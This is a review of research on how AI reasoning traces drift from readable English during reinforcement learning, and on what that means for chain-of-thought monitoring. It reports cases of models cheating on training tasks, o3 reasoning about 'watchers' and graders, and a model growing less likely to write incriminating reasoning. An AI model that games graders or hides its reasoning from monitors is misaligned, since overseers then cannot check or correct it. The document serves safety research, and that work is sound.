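# Forecasting how fast AI reasoning traces drift away from readable English during training

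## Reasoning traces, checkpoints and what counts as drift

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. The trace may be two lines of working for an arithmetic problem, or it can be many pages of plans, guesses and corrections for a programming task. Language drift is change in a model's wording, grammar or word meanings away from ordinary human usage. Drift in reasoning traces matters in practice because people and other models read the traces to check what a model is doing. Some recent models already write passages that people cannot follow.

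*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reprints one such passage from OpenAI's GPT-5. It came to light when METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated the model. The passage contains the line "Ear illusions." and, a little further on, "Now final code steps:", with nothing connecting them. Other cases are milder. In November 2025 METR published a trace from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, about whether to reuse stored programs, some of which may be invalid because of "banned crates or code illusions". Crates are code libraries in the programming language Rust. Programmers don't use the expression "code illusions", but the rest of the passage is clear enough for a reader to guess that it means code that only looks valid. METR had read 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, too few for it to draw confident conclusions.

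### How training treats the trace

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities. The two training methods that matter most here treat the reasoning trace very differently.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example texts, each with a prompt, a worked trace and an answer, and adjust the weights so that the model gives those texts a higher probability. The score depends on every word of the example trace, so a model that gives the example's wording a low probability scores badly even if it would have reached the right answer in its own private wording.

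Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts. The model writes a trace and an answer, an automatic check compares the answer with the known solution or runs a set of tests, and the update makes successful attempts more likely. In the version that Sullivan and Koller analyse, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches and 0 if it does not, regardless of the trace. Two attempts that end in the correct number earn the same reward even if one is written in clear English and the other reads like "Ear illusions." Sullivan and Koller prove that this kind of reward permits unlimited drift, while SFT keeps drift below a finite bound.

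Commercial training doesn't fit either description neatly. *The unintelligibility is ours*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the developers of DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model, also rewarded shorter traces and traces that kept to one language. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that OpenAI accidentally let grading models see the traces in some training runs for recent models, and that Anthropic has made the same mistake. Readable traces from a commercial model are therefore weak evidence about what happens when only the answer earns a reward.

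During training, developers periodically save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Anyone who has a checkpoint can run it like a finished model. Running the same prompts through a series of checkpoints produces a dated series of texts, roughly like the manuscripts a historical linguist studies. Outsiders seldom get a long series. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had traces from two checkpoints, which it received three days apart.

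### Why developers read traces

A monitor is a person or model that reads traces and flags those that suggest misbehaviour. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025) describes running one in real time while a frontier model trained. The monitor revealed ways the model was cheating on its tasks, as well as bugs in the training environment, early enough for the researchers to patch them. GPT-4o was an effective monitor even though it was a weaker programmer than the model it watched. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the trace do better than those that see only a model's actions. According to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), AI companies, outside testers and governments now use models as monitors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists monitoring of all tool-using work, traces included, among the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, which was released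 in September 2026.

The best-known case for monitoring reasoning traces is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other bodies. It argues that models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. The argument starts from the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models, in which information passes upwards through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down as text and reads it again. A sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the trace, which serves as the model's working memory. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, but they don't have to, and training could remove that tendency.

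The argument shows that some of the information is in the trace, but not that a human can read it. Korbak and colleagues concede that a model could in principle use words with meanings nobody else could decode. They trust the traces of present models because pretraining on human text leaves a strong tendency to use words as humans do, and drift is the gradual loss of that tendency.

The paper names further scaling of reinforcement learning as a threat to monitorability. Older training methods shaped a model's language almost entirely through text that humans had written or judged. Outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't, so it might no longer favour legible text, especially if developers put far more computing power into it. The paper presents this as a possibility and supports it with earlier experiments in which models trained on outcomes drifted away from legible English. It also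 lists as threats rewarding the trace directly, indirect pressure through the final answer, and architectures that reason without words. If monitorability falls during training, the paper suggests, developers might go back to an earlier checkpoint. That would waste the training done since then, so a usable forecast would help by warning them before the fall.

### Odd words, shifted meanings and missing steps

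Suppose a model is asked how many pens work if a shop has three boxes of 12 pens and 5 of the pens are broken. An ordinary trace would read, "Three boxes of 12 make 36 pens. Taking away the 5 broken ones leaves 31."

Suppose a later checkpoint writes, "Three boxes of 12 glimmer 36. Marinade 5: 31." Any reader would notice the strange words at once. Real traces look similar. Commenters on *The unintelligibility is ours* quote "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that preceded GPT-5. Such odd vocabulary is a nuisance, but a program can count it.

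Now suppose the checkpoint writes, "Three boxes of 12 make 36 pens. The librarian wants a whole number. Take away 5: 31." Every word is plain English, but the model has come to use "librarian" for the program that grades its answers, and a reader may think the librarian is a customer. This use of "librarian" matters much more to a safety monitor than "glimmer" does, because a model that writes about its grader may be trying to get a good grade rather than do the task.

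Something close to this happened during the training of o3. In a March 2026 post for OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya traced the terms "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" across its checkpoints. The model rarely used them early in reinforcement learning. Later it used them more often, and increasingly to refer to something outside the task's scenario, such as whoever might be overseeing or scoring it. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot the change. METR observed a related pattern in GPT-5, which uses "Redwood", the name of one safety research group, for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. Linguists call this sort of change broadening, and it is common in human languages.

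The last case is a trace whose full text is "Three boxes. 31." The words are ordinary and keep their usual meanings, but the trace omits the multiplication and the subtraction. Strictly, this is not language drift, because the language has not changed, but the reader still has less to follow. A length penalty alone could cause such omissions, so a forecaster who groups them with odd wording will get both wrong. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) give completeness a separate score, called coverage. By their definition, a trace in an unreadable cipher can have perfect coverage if an expert who deciphered it would find every step.

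### Legible, faithful, monitorable

Legibility is how well a given reader can follow a trace. Faithfulness is whether the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. A trace can have either property without the other. For example, a model could reach 31 by an internal shortcut and then write out a tidy derivation, which would be legible but unfaithful. A trace written in a private code would be illegible, but it could still be faithful if the answer depended on every word of it. Emmons and colleagues chose not to measure faithfulness because, they argued, nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to compare the trace with it.

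Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from the available evidence what a model is doing. Legibility is one of several conditions for it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. Neither reason involves the trace becoming harder to read. A drop in monitorability therefore doesn't prove drift, and a monitor may still fail when the trace is legible.

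In one of the o3 study's tests, which checks whether the model will falsify a log, a late reinforcement-learning checkpoint reasoned about grading or oversight in 54.9% of samples. The deployed model did so in 2.7%, and its rate of misbehaviour was 0.7%, down from 95.2% at the earlier checkpoint. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down thoughts about grading or oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which when they published, and a legibility score would not have helped them distinguish the two.

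### Putting a number on the distance

To say how far a model's language has moved, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how badly one probability distribution predicts samples from another. For distributions P and Q over a set of words w,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) × ln( P(w) / Q(w) )

With the natural logarithm the result is in units called nats, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical.

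Imagine a language with two words, "check" and "marinade", either of which can announce that the writer is about to verify a result. Human writers use "check" 99% of the time and "marinade" 1%. After some training, a model uses each half the time. With the human distribution first, the question is how badly the model predicts human text:

D(human‖model) = 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5) = 0.676 − 0.039 = 0.64 nats

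With the model first, the question is how badly human habits predict the model's text:

D(model‖human) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.61 nats

The second figure is larger because half of what the model writes is a word that humans hardly ever use here. The first is modest because the human word is still one the model uses often. As the model gives up "check", the order reverses:

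| Model's use of "check" / "marinade" | D(human‖model) | D(model‖human) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% / 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 1% / 99% | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 0.01% / 99.99% | 9.06 | 4.60 |

As "check" disappears, the column with the human distribution first grows without limit, while the other column can never exceed ln(100), about 4.61. Sullivan and Koller define language drift with the human distribution first, averaged over prompts, and their result about unlimited drift depends on that choice. They assume a finite vocabulary and finite text length, so the reverse divergence would have an upper limit, though that limit would be enormous for long texts.

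Counts of single words don't detect changes in meaning. If "librarian" appeared exactly as often as before but with a new meaning, both divergences would stay at zero. Sullivan and Koller apply the formula to whole traces together with their answers, which does detect the shift, since humans seldom mention librarians when solving an arithmetic problem about pens. But nobody can compute this divergence, because the human distribution over whole traces is unknown. They treat that distribution as a fixed reference point that exists but no one can observe.

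It is also debatable which human writing should be the standard for measuring drift. *The unintelligibility is ours* looks at DeepSeek V3.2, whose traces grow clipped as they go on, with dropped verbs and abbreviations such as "Dg" for "Dog". These abbreviations save no tokens, the words or pieces of words that models read and write. "Dog" is one token while "Dg" is two, and one abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the full words were restored. The paper therefore concludes that the model is imitating people's hasty notes rather than inventing a compressed language. On this view, such a trace has drifted far from edited prose but hardly at all from the way people write on scratch paper. Similarly, Sullivan and Koller hesitate to count a switch between English and Chinese as drift, because bilingual people do it too. Critics in the discussion accept much of the argument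 about shorthand but reply that it doesn't explain the shifted meanings in o3, and on the evidence from the checkpoints they are right.

### The forecasting question

The task is to predict how readable the reasoning traces from checkpoint n+k of a training run will be to a specified reader, using the traces from checkpoints 1 to n, and to estimate the uncertainty of that prediction.

Whether a trace counts as readable depends heavily on the reader. Emmons and colleagues judge legibility for the person who wrote the prompt, so they give the lowest score to a flawless trace in a different language from the prompt. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), use a weaker language model as the reader and test whether it can successfully continue a partial trace. A trace could be legible to one of these readers but not the other, so a forecast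 that doesn't specify its reader can't be checked against a definite outcome.

The prompts have to stay the same from checkpoint to checkpoint, or a change in the tasks will look like a change in the language. The step k also needs a unit, because developers may save checkpoints every hundred training updates or every ten thousand. A complete forecast, with invented figures, might be that this reader can follow 94% of the traces today and that there is a 90% probability that the share will be between 85% and 93% after 2,000 more updates. If a forecaster issues many such intervals and far more than a tenth of the outcomes fall outside them, the method is overconfident.

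Any such interval assumes that training continues in the same way, which it did not for o3. According to a commenter who worked on the OpenAI study, the shifts in meaning built up during reinforcement learning for capabilities, while the runs of "disclaim disclaim illusions" came almost entirely from the safety training that followed. A forecaster with every capabilities checkpoint would therefore have seen no sign of those runs.

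## Why training on final answers lets the wording change

Training that rewards only the final answer allows the wording of the trace to change. A forecaster also needs to know whether it will change and how fast, and researchers disagree about both.

### Drift before reasoning models

Researchers saw rewards distort the English of language models years before reasoning models existed. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained pairs of small neural networks on a guessing game. The speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes, and the listener, who sees both, tries to pick the one described. Both players earn 1 point for a correct pick and lose 1 for a wrong one. After training, the researchers replaced the listener with people.

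A speaker trained only on the reward, with no English to start from, succeeded 98% of the time with the listener it had trained alongside but 50% of the time with people, which is no better than guessing. Another speaker is a closer parallel to a reasoning model because it learned English from picture captions before training on the reward. It succeeded 82% of the time with its partner and 62% with people, and one of its descriptions began "it is camping camping". A captioning model with no reward training reached 78% with people. Adding a KL penalty, which discourages the speaker from moving away from its original word probabilities, raised its success with people from 62% to 69%.

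Lazaridou and colleagues call this kind of broken grammar structural drift. They also found semantic drift, in which a fluent speaker used "tree" for the ground, and a subtler kind called pragmatic drift. To isolate pragmatic drift, they had the speaker choose among captions written by people, so odd wording was impossible. When the reward changed only how the speaker chose, people did slightly better than the trained listener (92% against 88%). When the reward also changed how the speaker and listener processed the images, the listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one game the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. People could only guess, but the listener picked correctly, so the speaker and listener must have given the sentence a private extra meaning.

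In RLVR, the same model writes the trace and reads it to produce the answer, so using a private convention carries no penalty. But today's models start with a far better command of English than those small networks had, so the games are poor evidence of how much drift to expect.

### Three theorems

Sullivan and Koller put the argument into mathematical form. Write H for the distribution of human text and π for the model. For any prompt x, each assigns a probability to every pair of trace and answer. In these symbols, their measure of drift from the previous section, averaged over prompts (E_x), is:

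LD(π) = E_x [ D( H(·|x) ‖ π(·|x) ) ]

They model a training run as a list of checkpoints π₀, π₁, …, πₙ. In an RLVR run, the average probability of the correct answer never falls from one checkpoint to the next. In an SFT run, the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the model predicts the example texts, never rises. They also assume that every possible text has nonzero probability under H, the example texts and the model.

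Their theorem about RLVR is that, for any starting model,

sup LD(πₙ) = ∞

where the supremum (the least upper bound) covers every RLVR run from that model. However much drift one names, some run exceeds it without losing any reward. To prove this, they take the correct answer to each prompt and the trace that a human would be least likely to write. They imagine a model π* that always produces this pair, and blend it with the starting model:

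πₙ = 1/(n+1) × π₀ + n/(n+1) × π*

At n = 9, the blend behaves like the starting model a tenth of the time and otherwise writes gibberish followed by the right answer. If the starting model solved 60% of the problems, the blend solves 96%. Each ordinary trace is a tenth as likely as it was under the starting model. As n grows, those probabilities approach zero and the divergence grows without limit, roughly as ln(n+1).

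The same trick fails for SFT, where

sup LD(πₙ) ≤ γ < ∞

Let S be the distribution that the example texts come from. The drift splits into two parts:

D(H‖π) = D(H‖S) + E_H [ ln( S/π ) ]

Training can't change D(H‖S), the distance between human writing and the examples. The remaining term grows if the model gives human-like texts much less probability than S does. But S gives those texts some probability, so a model that gave them almost none would predict the examples worse, which by definition never happens in an SFT run.

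The bound γ may be too large to be useful, because it grows with the largest ratio H/S for any single text. If humans write some text one time in a million and the example distribution produces it one time in 10²⁰, γ is at least about a hundred trillion nats.

The remaining theorem connects drift with performance. For every drift limit ε there is a looser limit δ > ε such that

max { reward : LD ≤ δ } > max { reward : LD ≤ ε }

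A model that earns the highest possible reward never gives a wrong answer. Humans sometimes do, so this model assigns zero probability to some of what humans write, which makes its drift infinite. Blending a little of this model into the best model within the drift limit ε raises the reward. No model within the limit can earn more than the best one, so the blend must exceed the limit. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers cannot cap drift without also capping the reward.

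### What the theorems leave open

None of this determines how fast the wording drifts. In the RLVR proof, n numbers a series of hypothetical models, not training steps. Any of the blends can follow the starting model directly, so a run of two checkpoints can drift by any amount. The theorem also allows a run of a million updates with no drift. Sullivan and Koller write that they have not established how steeply drift must rise with reward, and that an SFT run may well drift further than an RLVR run on the same task.

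The proofs also cover any possible probability distribution, but a real model writes its traces and its answers with the same weights, so it can't easily learn to write gibberish in its traces while keeping its answers in clear English.

LD also rises when a model's wording becomes more uniform, which is a more awkward problem. Suppose people introduce a check in four ways, each a quarter of the time: "Let me check", "Checking", "To verify" and "Double-checking". A model writes "Let me check" 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. Its divergence from the human habit is 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.97) + 0.75 × ln(0.25/0.01), or about 2.08 nats. The model from the previous section that wrote "marinade" half the time scored only 0.64 on a comparable choice. By this measure, the model that writes "Let me check" has drifted more than three times as far, although any reader would understand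 it.

In the theorem about reward, the drift can come entirely from the answers. Suppose people get the final number wrong 10% of the time, whatever working they have written, and a model writes traces with exactly the human distribution but makes fewer slips at the end:

| Model's error rate | LD (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.14 |
| 0.01% | 0.60 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.52 |

Each tenfold cut in errors adds about 0.23 nats, without limit, while the traces stay perfectly human.

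Sullivan and Koller anticipate this objection with the example of a frontier problem on which human reasoning traces mostly lead to wrong answers. If a model kept writing those traces but followed them with correct answers, it would have to be reading them differently from a human, so their meaning would have changed even if their wording had not.

The reply works for a model that keeps the faulty human traces. But a model could also write more of the rare human traces that are correct, as a good mathematician would. That changes the distribution of traces, so it counts as drift under LD, though an expert could follow every line. The reply is also weak on easy problems, because a model that only stops making slips hasn't changed the meaning of anything. So the theorem doesn't show that a model must become less legible to perform better.

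### The experiment on school arithmetic

Sullivan and Koller then looked for drift in practice. They used three small base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained each model separately by RLVR and by SFT on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems with worked solutions, with five random seeds for each combination and 30 runs in total.

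Since nobody can compute LD, the researchers measured legibility instead. They cut each trace at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and gave the fragments to three small instruction-following models without the original question. The models had to guess the trace's final answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The more often they guessed it, the more legible the researchers considered the trace. In a further test, the readers were four other versions of the model that wrote the trace, trained by the same method with different random seeds.

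Each legibility gap in this table is the area between the RLVR and SFT curves. A negative number means the RLVR traces were harder to follow.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after SFT | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Gap for instruct readers, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Gap for instruct readers, equal accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
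| Gap for sibling readers, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Gap for sibling readers, equal accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

In the accuracy before training, a problem counts as solved if either the first or the last answer was right, because the untrained models tended to answer and then go on to invent new questions. Qwen could already solve most of the problems it would solve after training, and about two-thirds of its measured gain from RLVR came from learning to stop after the answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn the arithmetic. Sullivan and Koller therefore propose that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour, and that if a model can already do the task, RLVR only makes its existing habits more frequent and its language does not drift.

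This is plausible, but it is based on only three models, and Qwen was also much more accurate than the other two, so the novelty of the task isn't the only difference between them. The drift in the printed examples is also mild. A Llama model trained by RLVR, solving a problem about the price of grooming a dog, calls the $100 fee "the total cost of the dog". Another trace reduces 25 jewels to 23 by writing "2 - 25 = 23". These are real shifts in what the words and symbols refer to, but some traces from SFT are no better, such as a Gemma trace that contains "15 - 15 = 5 cars".

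The guessing test may also pick up differences unrelated to drift. Several of the RLVR traces start by restating the facts of the problem line by line, so a fragment cut at the halfway point contains less of the calculation and gives the reader less information to guess from, even if the English is plain. In the checks on whether the models used their traces, swapping in a trace from a different problem lowered the probability of the original answer in every run, so the traces did affect the answers.

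Sullivan and Koller conclude from the sibling test that each RLVR run drifts in its own direction, so even a model trained on the same data might be unable to monitor its sibling. The figures support this only weakly, because traces that were harder for every reader would also be harder for siblings. For Llama and Gemma, the gap was smaller with sibling readers than with instruct readers in all four comparisons. The readers differ between the tests, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the smaller gap is weak evidence that the seeds share part of the change.

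The experiment's main limitation for forecasting is that it doesn't track legibility over the course of a training run. It only compares chosen RLVR checkpoints with chosen SFT checkpoints.

### Four explanations for odd words

The theorems explain why a reward for answers doesn't penalize a word like "marinade", but not how the word first gets into a trace or why it spreads.

One proposal, from the forum post *A theory regarding the cause of strange words in the CoT*, is that training reinforces odd words that happen to appear in successful attempts. Its author calls this very speculative. The reward depends on the answer, but the update changes the probability of every word in the attempt. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the pens problem and four succeed. If "marinade" appears in three of the successes and one of the failures, the update makes it more likely, even though it didn't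 help.

Over many batches such accidents should cancel out, since a useless word will turn up just as often in failures as in successes. That leaves a random walk, with nothing to pull the wording back. The post also argues that odd words should spread faster later in training, when more attempts succeed and earn a reward. That doesn't hold for GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same prompt. A success scores 1 when half the attempts succeed, but only 0.33 when 90% do.

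Odd wording could also be a leftover habit with no function. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tracked the word "wait", which reasoning models write before they reconsider a step. They examined 18 runs in which reinforcement learning started directly from a base model that didn't use the word. Accuracy on a set of competition problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of the runs. The word nearly always came from training data. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers released checkpoints from every stage, it appeared at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the main pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, a later stage whose data included reasoning traces.

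Reinforcement learning did change how models used "wait" once the word was in their reasoning. In one OLMo-3 run, its frequency rose from 4.9 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17.0 at step 1,900, then fell to 12.4. Its form also became less orderly, going from "Wait," at the start of a sentence to strings like "wait, wait". Kou and colleagues tested the word's function by planting arithmetic errors in the model's working. After reinforcement learning, the model was quicker to express doubt whether or not there was an error, so "wait" had kept some of its use but become less precise. Their own training recipe, starting from the same base, did not multiply the word's frequency, and another of their runs eliminated it from a model that had learned it through fine-tuning. A rate estimated from one recipe may therefore be of little use in forecasting another.

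Pressure to shorten traces is a third possible cause. Long traces cost money, so developers penalise length, and *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) warns that strong penalties could push models towards a condensed language that people can no longer expand. This would explain dropped verbs and articles, but not "disclaim disclaim illusions", which spends tokens on repetition, or DeepSeek's abbreviations, which save no tokens. It also wouldn't explain why the small Llama models' RLVR traces were often wordier than their SFT ones.

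Finally, odd words may be useful private shorthand. In Jose's 2025 study, models did considerably worse when they had to answer without the illegible parts of their traces. The o3 terms "watchers" and "scoreboard" also look like working vocabulary, because the model used them in consistent ways. A commenter who worked on that research compared o3's traces from before safety training to the notes he types on his phone, which nobody else could read. Even people who think much of o3's language serves a purpose accept that the long repeated runs probably do nothing.

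More than one of these explanations may hold for a single model, and each implies a different forecast. Wording condensed by a length penalty should change when developers change the penalty. Useful shorthand should become more common as the tasks get harder. Words that spread by luck should vary in frequency with no steady trend to extrapolate.

### The case that drift is not the default

There is a good theoretical reason to expect RLVR to leave wording unchanged. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning is biased towards the solutions to a new task that are closest to the original model. It trains on the model's own samples, so an update can only reweight things the model already writes. SFT instead trains the model to imitate texts the developers supply, even if they are very different from what it would write.

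Suppose a base model solves the pens problem in plain English 30% of the time, solves it in odd language 1% of the time and fails the other 69%. If we keep only the successes, plain English makes up 30/31 of the output, about 97%, and odd language the other 3%, so the ratio between them is still 30 to 1. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions that always succeed, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model, measured as KL(new‖base). That divergence is ln(1/0.31), or 1.17 nats, compared with 4.61 nats for a model that always solved the problem in odd language. They also prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, policy-gradient training (the family of methods that includes GRPO) converges on the closest successful solution the model can represent.

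This result is compatible with the theorems about drift, and the apparent disagreement comes almost entirely from the choice of measure. The model that always succeeds and keeps the 30-to-1 ratio has infinite drift under Sullivan and Koller's definition because it never gives a wrong answer. Yet it is also the closest possible solution, and 97% of its traces are in plain English.

Small-scale experiments support the theory. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. RL, with a reward for success and no KL penalty, left the model's scores on unrelated tests nearly unchanged, while SFT reached the same skill but weakened older abilities. To find the cause, they compared four training methods. The two that trained on the model's own samples kept it close to the base model, whether or not they also used its failures, while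 the two that trained on outside texts moved it further away. They say they don't know whether the pattern holds for frontier models.

SFT gave more legible traces in the GSM8K experiment, even though it moves a model further, because its examples were clear worked solutions. The base model rambled, so moving far from it meant moving towards readable text. Staying close to the starting model preserves legibility only if that model was legible.

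The argument also depends on the base model already having plain-English solutions that training can reweight. If the model almost never solves a task, its first few successes may come in any form, and training will build on those. Sullivan and Koller accept RL's Razor for familiar tasks but expect drift on new ones, which are the tasks developers most want models to learn.

In some measurements, RLVR made traces more useful to a monitor. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two reasoning models of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters for 800 steps on different kinds of data. In most of their tests, they planted a hint in the prompt and asked a monitor to tell from the trace whether the hint had influenced the model. The score is the share of influenced cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of uninfluenced cases it correctly clears, so a perfect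 score is 1. The table measures the later gain from the best score in the first 300 steps.

| Training data | Gain, steps 0–300 | Further gain, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Everything except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

A linear forecast from the first 300 steps would have been far too optimistic about the next 500, and for mathematics it would have got the direction wrong. The gains in monitorability also didn't follow from better reasoning, since in some settings monitorability fell as accuracy rose.

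Xiong and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the models settling on a narrower set of responses and paying more attention to the prompt. LD counts a narrower set of responses as drift, so a model's LD score could worsen over the same steps in which its traces become easier to monitor. Still, both models had already been trained on long reasoning traces before RLVR began, and the run lasted only 800 steps. The study is good evidence that early RLVR need not damage traces, but weak evidence about long training.

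### The dispute over Claude's readable traces

Anthropic's Claude models write traces in clear, rather polite English, and in 2026 researchers on the forum LessWrong debated why. Some said Claude showed that a well-run training process keeps traces legible without special effort. Others, including the commenter who had worked on the o3 research, replied that Anthropic had put pressure on the traces, intentionally or not.

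Such pressure can arise even if no grader sees a trace. *A Concrete Roadmap* describes feedback spillover, in which training on a model's output also changes its trace. Since the same weights produce both, a model that learns to write friendly, clear answers may start to reason in the same style. What appears in a trace also tends to reappear in the answer, so penalising something in answers discourages the traces that lead to it. A model can also inherit this pressure from earlier models. According to the forum discussion, Anthropic said it stopped rewarding traces directly with Claude 4.5, but it still started those models off on traces from earlier models trained with such rewards.

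The sceptics took that as support for their view. They argued that if outcome training reliably ruined legibility, the newer Claude models should have become harder to read once the direct reward stopped. They hadn't, so a good starting point seemed to be enough to keep the traces readable. This argument became much weaker when it emerged that Anthropic had accidentally exposed traces to graders in some later training as well.

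A better argument from the sceptics is that Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi all write traces much closer to ordinary English than o3's, even though several of them are more capable than o3. Later OpenAI models have similar quirks to o3, but they may have learned them from o3's traces, so they may not be separate evidence. The usual reply to the sceptics is that the other companies may also have applied pressure to keep traces legible. One sceptic objected that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because its defenders can count illegible traces as confirmation and attribute legible ones to intervention.

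That objection is fair for comparisons between companies, since outsiders seldom know how a company trained its model. The o3 checkpoints are better evidence because they show word meanings shifting within a single run. DeepSeek also reported poor readability and mixed languages in R1-Zero, which it trained with reinforcement learning alone, although one sceptic found its traces easier to read than o3's. These cases show that drift can happen in serious training runs, but they are too few to show that it happens by default. The open runs that Kou and colleagues examined suggest that drift depends heavily on the training recipe.

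Training the trace directly doesn't always keep it readable. The safety training that filled o3's traces with "disclaim disclaim illusions" was supervised fine-tuning on traces, which is supposed to cause only limited drift. The result surprised people on both sides of the argument.

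## How legibility is measured and what the measurements show

Much of the argument about o3, Claude and DeepSeek is based on people's impressions from reading traces. A forecast needs a measure computed the same way at every checkpoint. Researchers have tried several metrics, and the results don't always agree. Claude models' traces were unusually readable in one study, but in another a Claude model's traces were the least useful to a monitor.

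### Grades from a language model

The simplest method is to ask a language model to rate how readable each trace is. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, did this for 14 models. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often filled their traces with nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, then gave coherent answers. Claude models' traces were notably more legible. Larger models tended to write less legible traces than smaller ones trained the same way, and legibility fell as the questions got harder.

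Jose also cut traces off at a legibility threshold and made the models answer from what was left, to test whether the illegible text helped them answer correctly. Accuracy fell by 53%. This suggests the models were using text that a monitor couldn't follow, although the cut may also have removed later readable reasoning.

The scores for R1 depended on which company was running it. R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can host it, and Jose had used it through OpenRouter, which passes requests to hosting companies. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist suspected that the host, Targon, had set the model up badly, and reran the experiment with a different host, Novita. The rest of the design stayed the same, with three attempts at each of 100 graduate-level science questions, presented without their multiple-choice options. GPT-4o again graded the traces, giving higher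 scores to less legible ones.

| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Jose's paper gives a higher figure for the worst Targon traces, 29.4%, which nostalgebraist could not reproduce from the published data. The discrepancy makes little difference, since no Novita trace scored above 5.

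The accuracy figures are the strongest part of the argument. On the questions where Targon's traces averaged 7 or more, Targon's answers were wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. A badly configured copy of a model is unlikely to be better at science than a good one, so Novita's copy was probably closer to the R1 that DeepSeek released.

Jose found this convincing, and conceded that bad setups had contaminated the results and that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. But Jose still argued that an illegible passage may help a model even if a legible one would have helped it more, and that a monitor would still be unable to read it. The results for QwQ may still hold, though Jose wasn't confident of that, but the R1 scores are no longer usable as evidence that reinforcement learning ruins legibility.

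This matters when comparing checkpoints, because a trace depends on the server's settings as well as the model's weights. Jose mentions that a lower temperature, which makes a model choose likely words more often, also reduces illegible text. If a developer changed such a setting between two checkpoints, the result could look like sudden drift. In hindsight, Jose recommends testing each host's accuracy before measuring anything else.

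The grader is another source of error. Jose acknowledged that GPT-4o had inflated some scores for reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. The grader penalized one of the three Novita traces that scored 5 partly for using SMILES, because it might confuse readers who didn't know it. SMILES is a standard way of writing molecules as text, and a chemist would have had no trouble reading it.

### Handing part of the working to a weaker model

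In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito measured legibility with a task instead of a grader's opinion. They gave a weak model the first part of a stronger model's trace and let it continue from there. If the weak model can use the trace, it should reach the right answer more often as it sees more of the steps.

They call the resulting score transfer utility. Write f(x) = 1 if weak model W gets problem p right after seeing the first x% of the trace, and 0 if it doesn't. For a strong model T, the success rate at x is an average over the problems P and then over the set S of weak models:

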